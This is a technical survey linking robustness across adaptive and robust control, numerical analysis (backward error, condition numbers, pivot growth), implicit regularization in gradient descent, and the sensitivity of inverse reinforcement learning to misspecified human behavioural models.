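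Unlike LQG, H-infinity design put robustness into the objective. *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) traces the approach to a 1979 conference paper by Zames and recommends formulating design as a mixed sensitivity problem. The designer typically minimises the peak of a weighted combination of S and T, and so works directly on the margins that LQG did not account for. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) says that robust control was commonly viewed as a reaction to perceived inadequacies of optimal control, and that the distinction between them had since effectively disappeared.

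### Controllers that learn while they act

An adaptive controller adjusts its gains as it runs, so its designer does not need to know the plant's parameters in advance. In the model-reference version, the designer specifies an ideal response, and the controller adjusts its gains based on the gap between the plant's output and that response. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers stabilise the plant from any starting point.

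These proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of the plant's poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. This difference determines how the plant responds to very fast signals, where models are least accurate. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined what happens when a real plant violates the assumption.

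They found the weakness in the rule that adjusts the gains. A gain k changes at a rate proportional to w·e, where e is the tracking error and w is a signal in the loop. Suppose that both contain a sine wave of the same frequency:

w = b + c·sin(ωt), e = a·sin(ωt + φ).

The average of their product is ½·a·c·cos φ, so unless φ is exactly 90 degrees, a steady oscillation in the error moves k in one direction for as long as it lasts. A bounded error can produce an unbounded change in k, which means the adjustment rule has infinite gain in the sense of the small-gain theorem, and the theorem guarantees no tolerance. In the original proofs the error dies out and the drift stops, but a persistent disturbance prevents the error from dying out.

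Rohrs and colleagues simulated a controller designed for the plant 2/(s+1), when the true plant was 2/(s+1) times 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The extra factor is a pair of fast, well-damped lags. At 1 radian per second, it changes the gain by less than half a percent and the phase by 7.5 degrees. The controller computes u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where y is the plant's output and r is the command. Its gains start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. If the gains stayed there, the loop would be very robust, because it becomes unstable only when k_y reaches about −17, which is 26 times its starting value.

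With adaptation switched on and a constant command of 2, a disturbance of 0.5·sin(16.1t) made the loop unstable. The plant lags by 180 degrees at that frequency, so the growing gain reinforces the oscillation. With a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t), the output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation while k_y drifted away, and the loop failed within ten minutes of simulated time. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues saw this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability.

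The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to destabilise the loop, so a test of any fixed length can miss the problem. Monitoring the gains is also unreliable, because when the command itself contained a wave at 16.1 radians per second, the loop went unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that was stable in the linearised analysis.

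Åström offered a rival explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In this example, any pair of gains that adds up to 0.5 gives the correct steady output, including −0.65 and 1.15 but also −17 and 17.5, which is on the edge of instability. A disturbance can push the gains from one such pair to another without causing a steady error that would push them back. On this account, the remedy is a command that varies enough at low frequencies to determine both gains. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", so if the commands do not vary enough, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

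Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer signals help, but argued that even then an adaptive controller may tolerate only an extremely small error. In an earlier report with the same title as their 1985 paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the 1985 paper, they restricted this conclusion to algorithms implemented exactly as they appeared in the literature they cited.

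In a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), various robustness modifications follow Rohrs's example, and guaranteed margins for adaptive systems appear only much later. One common modification, the dead zone, stops adaptation when the error is no larger than disturbances alone could cause. Another, leakage, steadily pulls the gains towards preset values. Projection keeps them within a preset range. Each requires the designer to supply a number that the original proofs did not need, such as a limit on the disturbance or on the gains.

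In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants. Their proof requires access to all the plant's states, and the optimal regulator's margins depend on the same condition. Rohrs and colleagues had also proposed "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues developed a related arrangement in which the adaptive algorithm only proposes a controller, and a separate algorithm decides whether to use it based on that controller's recent history.

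### Small errors in the controller itself

H-infinity and μ-based methods allow for errors in the plant model but usually assume the controller is implemented exactly. But digital hardware rounds a controller's coefficients, and engineers adjust them on site. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gave examples from several optimal and robust design methods in which extremely small changes to the controller's coefficients could make the closed loop unstable.

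Their first example came from the textbook by Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum. The plant is (s−1)/(s²−s−2), and the controller is designed to maximise the factor by which the plant's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. That factor is 3.5, but the loop also becomes unstable if the gain falls by 0.08% or the phase changes by 0.17 degrees. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, explain that the plant and the controller each have an unstable pole, so the Nyquist curve must encircle −1 twice. Maximising the tolerated rise in gain shifts the curve to the right until its left side almost touches −1.

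This explanation supports one of the replies to Keel and Bhattacharyya. In the exchange *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that changing the optimisation criterion or the implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected every point.

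Moreira and Basilio tested the point about the criterion on the first example. They minimised the peak of S and obtained a much simpler controller, which keeps the loop stable for gain factors from 0.75 to 1.50 and tolerates errors of up to 14.2% in all its coefficients. These margins are still modest, but much of the difficulty comes from the plant, which has an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1. By a standard bound, the peak of S is then at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 for any stabilising controller, so the curve of L must come within a distance of 1/3 of −1.

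Moreira and Basilio's strongest criticism is of how Keel and Bhattacharyya measured fragility. The original measure treats a controller's coefficients as one vector and divides the length of the smallest destabilising change by the length of that vector. For a magnetic suspension controller, this gave a tolerance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. But the coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, and the smallest destabilising change, of length 1,179, falls almost entirely on a coefficient of 1,468, which it cuts by 80%. The reported tolerance is tiny only because the calculation divides this change by the much larger coefficients. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58%.

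Some controllers are still fragile by the new measure. The one in the first example tolerates only 0.0377%. Makila had found a numerical error in its derivation, but the corrected version still tolerates only 0.14%. Fragility also depends on how engineers represent and implement a controller. Paattilammi and Makila (1999), in *Fragility and robustness*, conceded that fragility can be a problem when engineers choose the criterion or the implementation carelessly. Makila (2001), in *On stability, robustness and fragility*, showed that for one class of control problems, some standard ways of representing a controller can have vanishing margins against coefficient errors.

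In *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers*, a short paper first submitted to a 1998 conference, Abdallah and Perez-Gonzalez (2012) instead blame fragility on the number of coefficients. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. With 14 coefficients, as in the suspension controller, 77% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so an error drawn at random from the ball will probably be close to the largest allowed. This argument does not show how far away the stability boundary is, which also depends on the plant and the design. It gives some support to two remedies that they attribute to Keel and Bhattacharyya: include coefficient errors in the design problem from the start, and look for controllers with fewer coefficients or a fixed structure.

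## How do numerical analysts separate a sensitive problem from a faulty method?

A computed answer can be wrong because the method made large errors or because the problem magnified tiny ones. Wilkinson (1970), in *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, described encountering this difference during the war, when he had to solve twelve linear equations in twelve unknowns on a desk calculator at the British Armament Research Department. He used Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove one unknown at a time. When one equation in one unknown remains, its solution gives the other unknowns in turn.

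Wilkinson kept ten decimals. The original coefficients were about 1 in size, but the coefficient in the last equation began with four zeros after the decimal point, so he expected at most six correct figures in the answer. When he substituted his solution into the original equations, all twelve left-hand sides agreed with the right-hand sides to ten figures, as closely as they would have for the exact solution rounded to ten figures. He still believed that only six figures of his solution were correct. He told his taskmaster that he had exactly solved a system whose right-hand side differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

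After the war, Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory, where many mathematicians expected elimination to fail on systems of even modest size. Published bounds suggested that errors would grow like 4ⁿ for n equations. For 18 equations, that factor is about 70 billion, enough to destroy all ten digits carried in the calculation. Wilkinson solved a system of that size with Leslie Fox, Charles Goodwin and Alan Turing, who was convinced the attempt would fail. The solution satisfied the equations to ten decimals, and a later refinement showed that it had almost six correct figures.

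According to Hammarling and Higham, Wilkinson first analysed errors this way in programs for finding the zeros of polynomials, and recognised the approach as a general tool only through his later work on eigenvalues. He credited von Neumann and Goldstine's 1947 paper with the first such analysis.

### Condition number times backward error

Wilkinson's solution had a forward error of about one part in a million and a backward error of about one part in ten billion. The condition number connects the two. Suppose that a method should compute f(z) but returns f(z + δ), the exact answer for slightly different data. If f is smooth and δ is small, a straight-line approximation gives

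f(z + δ) − f(z) ≈ f′(z)·δ.

Dividing by f(z) turns both errors into relative ones:

relative forward error ≈ |z·f′(z)/f(z)| × |δ/z|.

The factor |z·f′(z)/f(z)| is the condition number, usually written κ, and |δ/z| is the relative backward error. The condition number for subtracting 1 from 1.0001 is about 10,000, because a small relative change in 1.0001 is a large change relative to the result, 0.0001. Each factor of ten in the condition number can mean one fewer correct digit in the result.

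For a problem with several inputs and outputs, the condition number is the largest possible ratio of output error to input error, in the limit of small input errors. It depends on the problem and its data, not on the method. *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It* contrasts it with backward stability, which is a property of the method. A method is backward stable if its backward error is small for all data.

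The difference shows up in two pairs of equations. The first is

x + y = 2, x + 1.0001y = 2.0001,

with the solution (1, 1). Changing the last number to 2.0002 moves the solution to (0, 2). Now suppose that a method returns (0, 2) for the original equations. Its answer is wrong by 100%, but the first equation balances exactly and the second is off by only 0.0001. An error in y hardly shows in either equation, because an opposite error in x almost cancels it. The small residuals in Wilkinson's calculation had the same cause.

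The second pair is

0.0001x + y = 1, x + y = 2,

whose solution is very close to (1, 1). Suppose that someone works to three significant digits and uses the first equation to remove x from the second. This means subtracting 10,000 times the first equation, which gives −9,999y = −9,998. Both numbers round to −10,000, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 0. Putting (0, 1) into the second original equation gives 1 instead of 2. If the calculator swaps the equations before starting, the same three-digit arithmetic gives (1, 1).

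To compare the two failures, write each system as Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients. The residual r of a computed answer x̂ is b − Ax̂, the amount by which the equations fail to balance. The lecture notes *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* credit Rigal and Gaches with an exact formula for the backward error when both A and b may change:

backward error = ‖r‖ / (‖A‖·‖x̂‖ + ‖b‖).

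Here the size of a vector is its ordinary length, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

| System | Answer returned | Relative forward error | Backward error | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 2, x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 | (0, 2) | 100% | 0.0015% | 40,000 |
| 0.0001x + y = 1, x + y = 2 | (0, 1) | 71% | 26% | 2.6 |

In the first row, the method did almost nothing wrong, and a different method working to the same precision could not be relied on to do better. The user needs more precise data or a different question. In the second row, the problem is easy and the method is at fault.

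### Why the condition number gives the distance to failure

The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector divided by the smallest (MathWorks, *what is the condition number of a matrix*, 2017). The matrix in the first system stretches a vector close to (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and a vector close to (1, −1) by a factor of 0.00005, so its condition number is 40,000.

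This ratio is the worst case over all right-hand sides. For the right-hand side (1, −1), the solution is (20,001, −20,000), and changing −1 to −1.0001 moves it by only 0.005%. But the solution is sensitive to errors in the matrix. Lowering the coefficient 1.0001 by 0.00005 doubles y to −40,000.

A matrix is singular if it sends some nonzero vector to zero. The equations then have either no solution or infinitely many. In the example, the two equations describe lines that are almost parallel, and a singular matrix would make them exactly parallel. To find how close the nearest singular matrix is, write the changed matrix as

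A + E = A(I + A⁻¹E).

If A is invertible but A + E is singular, then A⁻¹E sends some nonzero vector to its own negative. So the size of A⁻¹ times the size of E is at least 1, which means the size of E is at least A's smallest stretching factor. The small-gain theorem uses the same argument.

An error of exactly that size is enough, because one can choose E to cancel what A does to the vector it stretches least. In the example, E lowers the diagonal coefficients, 1 and 1.0001, by 0.000025 and raises the other two by the same amount. As a matrix, this change has size 0.00005. Dividing by the original matrix's size, 2, gives a relative distance of 1/40,000, the reciprocal of the condition number. This result is a case of Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem on low-rank approximation.

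The amplification also increases as the error in the coefficients approaches the margin. The lecture notes' derivation implies that, if the coefficients have a relative error ε, the relative error in the solution can be up to κ/(1 − κε) times the total relative error in the data. This factor is twice the condition number κ at half the distance to the nearest singular matrix, and it becomes infinite at the full distance.

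Many other problems have a similar relation between sensitivity and distance to failure. Demmel (1987), in *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem*, calls a problem ill-posed if its condition number κ is infinite, and explains the relation by how fast κ changes as the data change. If the slope of κ lies between m·κ² and M·κ², for constants m and M, then 1/κ falls by at most M per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of 1/(Mκ). Along the steepest path, it falls by at least m per unit of distance, so it reaches zero within 1/(mκ). Demmel shows that one or both of these inequalities hold for matrix inversion, eigenvalues and eigenvectors, zeros of polynomials, and pole assignment, in which a control engineer chooses feedback to give a loop specified rates of growth or decay.

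Without such a condition, a highly sensitive problem need not be close to failure. The function tanh(1000z) rises from almost −1 to almost 1 in a narrow band around zero, where its slope reaches 1,000. In terms of absolute errors, the amplification factor is therefore large near zero, but no ill-posed point exists because the slope is finite everywhere.

### The stability radius

The stability radius of a stable control system is the size of the smallest change to its matrix that makes the system unstable. Take x′ = Ax, where x is now a list of state variables. The system reaches the edge of instability when it can sustain an oscillation at some frequency ω, which happens when jωI − A is singular. By the Eckart–Young argument, the size of the smallest change that does this at a given ω is the smallest stretching factor of jωI − A. The stability radius is the minimum of this factor over all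 frequencies. As in the one-state loop, it equals the reciprocal of the H-infinity norm of (sI − A)⁻¹, which maps a push on the states to the states themselves.

The stability radius can be much smaller than the decay rates suggest. Consider the system

x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂′ = −x₂.

Both rates of decay are 1, but if x₁ feeds back into x₂ with a coefficient of only 0.01, one of the rates becomes zero and the system no longer settles. The stability radius is just under 0.01, so someone who took the decay rate as the margin would overestimate it a hundredfold.

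### Checking the answer in hand

Before removing an unknown, Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting picks the equation in which that unknown has the largest coefficient. No multiplier then exceeds 1, which prevents the failure in the three-digit example. Entries can still double at every step, so in an n-by-n matrix they can grow by a factor of up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. *Entry growth in Gaussian elimination* (Shah and Urschel, 2026) recounts that, for every n, Wilkinson constructed a matrix that reaches this limit.

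Large entries matter because rounding errors are proportional to them. The standard bound on the solution's relative error is the product of the machine precision, the condition number, this growth factor and a polynomial in n. Spielman and Yu (2026), in *Large Growth Happens*, point out that with the usual 16 digits, the worst-case growth would make the bound useless beyond about 50 equations. Yet Python, MATLAB and Julia use this method by default to solve general linear systems, often with thousands of unknowns.

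Users can do so because they can check each answer afterwards. The residual gives the backward error of that answer, however badly the method might behave on other data. Netlib's *Standard Error Analysis*, part of the guide to the linear algebra library LAPACK, explains that the library's expert routines compute this error and also estimate the condition number. Multiplying the backward error by the condition number gives an estimated bound on the forward error. Solving n = 1,000 equations takes about 670 million operations. Computing the exact condition number would add twice that many, but estimating it adds only a small multiple of n², or a few million. The estimate is very occasionally too low, and researchers have constructed examples in which it is badly wrong.

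According to *What Is Backward Error?*, an answer is as good as can be expected if its backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data. The user has to supply that uncertainty, because the residual measures only how well the answer fits the equations as written.

The condition number is uncertain too, because the user computes it from the same imperfect data. Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) notes that for many problems the condition number of the condition number is approximately the condition number itself. In the example with a condition number of 40,000, the relative distance to the nearest singular matrix is 0.000025. If the matrix has a relative error of up to 0.00001, the true distance is between 0.000015 and 0.000035, so the true condition number is between about 29,000 and 67,000. If the relative error can reach 0.000025, the true condition number has no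 upper limit, because the true matrix could be singular.

### Errors in each entry, and the choice of units

All the distances above are normwise, so one number measures the change to the whole matrix. Componentwise analysis instead measures the change in each entry relative to that entry, and the two can give very different results. For the equations x = 1 and 0.0001y = 0.0001, the normwise condition number is 10,000, because subtracting 0.0001 from the small coefficient makes the matrix singular. But if every number is known to within 1%, y is wrong by at most about 2%, and only a 100% error in a coefficient makes the matrix singular. Multiplying the second equation by 10,000 reduces the normwise condition number to 1, so the apparent sensitivity came from the choice of units.

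The nearly parallel lines are different because changing each coefficient by 0.0025% can make them exactly parallel, whatever the units. The dispute over how to measure a controller's fragility depended on the same distinction.

Componentwise distances are usually closer to what the user knows about the data, but they are harder to compute. The normwise distance has a simple formula, whereas *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix* (Rump, 1997) cites a proof that finding the componentwise distance is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Control engineers face a similar trade-off with the structured singular value μ. The reciprocal relation can also fail under componentwise errors, since some least-squares problems are arbitrarily ill-conditioned even though changing their entries by less than 100% cannot make them ill-posed.

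### How likely is the worst case?

The worst-case bound for partial pivoting is correct, but it doesn't show how often large growth occurs. One response is to assume a probability distribution for the data. In *The probability that a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, Demmel (1988) used the geometry of the ill-posed problems to calculate how far a random problem is likely to be from the nearest ill-posed one.

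The growth factor took longer to analyse. Huang and Tikhomirov (2022), in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, proved that for matrices with independent, normally distributed entries, growth is at most polynomial in the number of equations, n, with probability close to 1. Urschel (2026), in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices*, sharpened this result by showing that growth is rarely much more than √n, settling a conjecture Trefethen made in the 1990s. For 1,000 equations, √n is about 32, while the worst-case growth factor is 2⁹⁹⁹.

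Experiments had also persuaded researchers that the probability of large growth falls exponentially with its size, but Spielman and Yu proved that it falls more slowly. They do not see this as a reason to abandon the method. For 1,000 equations, their formula guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻⁹¹⁰⁰⁰ for growth of 22,000, the smallest growth it covers, and no experiment could have settled a question about events that rare.

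Practical matrices are not random draws from a normal distribution. Shah and Urschel cite exponential growth that Wright found in boundary-value problems and Foster found in integral equations. In Wright's example, growth approached 2ⁿᐟ² even though no row had more than three nonzero entries. Smoothed analysis is a middle course that adds small random noise to the worst possible matrix. Urschel's bound for this case grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. The residual check needs no assumption about where the matrix came from, so it can catch a failure that the probabilistic theorem makes seem negligible.

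### A modified loss for gradient descent

Numerical analysts also use backward error for methods that follow a path through time. They ask which slightly different equation the computed steps follow almost exactly. Neural networks learn by a method of this kind. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce a loss L, which measures the network's errors on its training data. Each step has the form

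θ → θ − h∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient and h is the step size. With infinitely small steps, θ would follow a smooth path of steepest descent, but finite steps leave that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that they stay closer to the smooth descent path of a modified loss,

L + (h/4)·‖∇L‖².

The derivation compares one step with a short stretch of smooth motion. Let the smooth path have velocity f + h·f₁, where f = −∇L and f₁ is an unknown correction. After time h, it has moved by

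h·f + h²(f₁ + ½f′f) + smaller terms.

Gradient descent moves by exactly h·f, so the correction must be f₁ = −½f′f. Since f = −∇L, this equals −¼∇‖∇L‖², which adds the term (h/4)‖∇L‖² to the modified loss. The error in one step is then of order h³, compared with h² for the original loss.

The quadratic loss L = ½λθ² makes this easy to check. Its gradient is λθ, so the modified loss is ½λ(1 + hλ/2)θ². The table shows the factor by which θ changes over one step.

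| hλ | Gradient descent | Smooth path on L | Smooth path on modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9500 | 0.9512 | 0.9500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9000 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

Halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the error of the original loss by about 4 and that of the modified loss by about 8, as the theory predicts. When steps are large, the modified loss no longer describes gradient descent well. If hλ exceeds 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum, which no smooth descent path in one dimension can do. If hλ exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges, while the modified loss predicts very fast convergence. Barrett and Dherin also restrict their result to moderate step sizes. They could not calculate how large a step the result allows for real networks, but their experiments suggested that the allowed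 range overlaps substantially with the step sizes people use.

For a quadratic with one minimum, the extra term changes only the speed of descent. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, it can also change which minimum descent reaches. Barrett and Dherin study a model with two parameters, a and b, whose prediction is abx, so every pair with the right product is a minimum. Along the smooth path of the original loss, a² − b² stays constant. A gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − h²x²e², where e is the prediction error. Moderate steps therefore lead to pairs that are closer in magnitude, and in the experiments larger steps ended at minima with a smaller a² + b². The modified loss keeps the original's local minima, so this effect does not help training escape them.

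The original theorem covers gradient descent that uses all the training data at every step. Later work extends it to the methods that developers actually use:

- **Random subsets of the data.** *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) analyses training on small random batches, and *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) also treats games in which two networks train against each other.
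- **Momentum**, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result by Ghosh and colleagues that this multiplies the extra term by (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for the common choice β = 0.9. The quadratic gives the same factor if both methods have the same effective step size, which for momentum is h/(1 − β).
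- **Momentum with random batches.** *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) derives separate corrections for the memory of past steps and for the noise of random batches. The noise correction is inversely proportional to the batch size.
- **Adam**, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives corrections for Adam and the related RMSProp. For Adam, the penalty is on a modified sum of the gradient's absolute entries instead of its squared length.

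Measuring such a correction requires a carefully chosen reference path. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a test designed to recover Barrett and Dherin's term from observed parameter updates. The difference between a gradient descent step and −h∇L is always zero, because −h∇L is the step itself. The test must instead compare the step with the smooth path over the same time. Approximating that path with many smaller gradient descent steps would introduce some of the error the test is meant to measure.

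## How much do errors in a model of human behaviour distort the inferred goal?

People often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down as a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to estimate the reward function from their behaviour. The learner assumes a behavioural model, a rule that gives a person's policy for each possible reward function, and then looks for the reward function whose policy best explains the observed actions.

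*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three behavioural models as the most common. Under optimality, the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect by taking the action and then behaving optimally. The temperature parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so their estimates of future reward allow for their own later randomness.

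None of these models describes people exactly, so a learner always infers the reward from behaviour using a slightly wrong model. How much this matters depends on the problem's conditioning, much as it did for Wilkinson's linear equations. If the problem is well conditioned, a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee, and tea gives θ more reward. Under Boltzmann rationality, they choose tea with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)). If they choose tea 73% of the time, βθ is 1, and a learner that assumes β = 1 infers θ = 1. If their β is really 2, the true θ is 0.5, half the estimate.

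A small error in p also distorts the inferred θ, by 1/(p(1 − p)) times that error when β = 1. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99. So even this simple problem, which is well-conditioned when the person picks tea about half the time, becomes badly conditioned when they almost always pick it.

### A small error in the model and a large one in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in a behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the policies agree.

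A simple example illustrates their discouraging result. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward depends on an unknown parameter θ, and high numbers give the most reward when θ is close to 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. Below that threshold, the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval near 1 and is a billion times as likely to pick a number there as the model predicts.

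If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person still lands in it only about six times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. But if the learner's only observation comes from that interval, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, while the true value is close to 0.

Hong and colleagues generalise this example to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. However small the permitted model error, they can construct a human policy that stays within it in every state and still makes the inferred parameter wrong by at least half the width of its range. (The published inequality has a larger constant, which is impossible to satisfy when the estimate lies in the middle of the range.)

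The construction depends on data in which each observed action is the most likely one under the person's policy, yet actions very close to it are unlikely. A typical dataset would contain few such actions, so Hong and colleagues consider the failure unlikely in practice.

### A bound on the average error

Their encouraging result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameter:

expected |θ̃ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

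Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and the KL divergence is an average over the states the person visits. The amplification factor is 2/c, where c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. This requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. The learner picks the θ̃ that maximises the data's average log-likelihood under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at θ* is lower by at least (c/2)·|θ̃ − θ*|². This drop equals the KL divergence from the person's policy to the model at θ*, minus the same divergence at θ̃. The second divergence cannot be negative, so the drop is at most the first, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this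 proof needs it only for the model, which the learner chooses and can check.

The constant c measures how informative behaviour is about the reward. If actions hardly change when θ changes, c is small and the bound is weak. In the tea example, the curvature for β = 1 is p(1 − p). If θ must lie between 0 and 1, c is 0.197 and the amplification factor is about 10. If the learner assumes β = 1 when β is 2, the KL divergence is 0.026, so the bound on the squared error is 0.27, close to the actual value of 0.25. If θ could be as large as 4.6, where the person picks tea 99% of the time, the factor would rise to 202.

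The bound applies to the squared error, so reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the error itself by only a factor of 10.

Log-concavity rules out cases in which raising a reward makes an action first less attractive and then more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The policy gives "up" the same weight at θ = 2 as at θ = 8, so seeing someone go up doesn't favour either value. A person who plans ahead can easily produce this pattern, because two different plans may begin with the same step.

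For two particular human biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence itself. If the person discounts the future at a rate γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

A discount rate γ of 0.98 means that a reward one step later counts 98% as much. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. This bound is linear in the error but far too large to be useful here. The similar bound for people who misjudge the effects of their actions has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is also loose when people look far ahead.

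### What the experiments tested

The experiments gave much better results than these constants suggest. In three grid worlds of 8 by 4 cells, a simulated person could head for a goal with a reward of 3, at the risk of falling into lava, or settle for a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the true discount rate was 0.98. The learner had to infer which of 64 values from 1 to 4 was the goal's reward.

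Hong and colleagues varied two biases in simulated people. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and so favoured the goal too much, while others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. In one of the grids, the reward error rose especially fast as the belief about slipping got worse, but the KL divergence also rose fast, so it predicted the reward error better than the size of the error in the belief did.

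Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game. They also collected attempts by 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy.

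These tests cover plausible biases, but in each one the learner infers only a single number within a known range. In the human-data test, the assumed model also approaches the right answer as more of the correct policy is mixed in, which is a benign kind of error. The experiments therefore show little about cases where the learner must consider many possible reward functions.

### When are two reward functions close?

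Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a reward function a long way but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two reward functions that give 0.001 and −0.001 for success are very close together, but an agent that optimises one does the opposite of what the other rewards.

Two other changes leave the ranking of policies intact. Potential shaping gives the agent extra reward now and takes it back later, increased by just enough to offset discounting. Redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on its outcome but keeps the action's average reward the same.

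The STARC distance, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in *STARC* (2023), ignores all these changes. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the versions of a reward function that differ only by shaping and redistribution, take the smallest.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the distance between the results.

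The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. In between, it is the sine of half the angle between the two standardised reward functions. A distance of 0.5 is therefore an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives 0.71. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which doesn't match their formula.)

The STARC distance is preferable because it limits regret. Suppose an agent moves from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. The loss of true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such move, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. Like the gap metrics of control engineering, the STARC distance measures differences by their consequences. Ordinary distance has no such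 link to regret, and neither bound holds for EPIC, an older and more widely used alternative.

### Which errors can a behavioural model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate use this distance to define when an assumed model is ε-robust to a different true model. If the two models produce the same policy, possibly from different reward functions, those reward functions must be within ε of each other, so the learner's inferred reward is wrong by at most ε. The assumed model must also identify rewards to within ε when it is correct, and it must be able to produce every policy that the true model can.

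Optimality fails the second requirement for small ε. A person who always picks the best of three options reveals nothing about how the other two compare, so very different reward functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly.

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are ε-robust to exactly those people who behave as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of their true one. This is a backward-error condition, since it holds when a small change to the reward would make the assumed model exactly right. It is hard to check because the learner is still trying to find the true reward.

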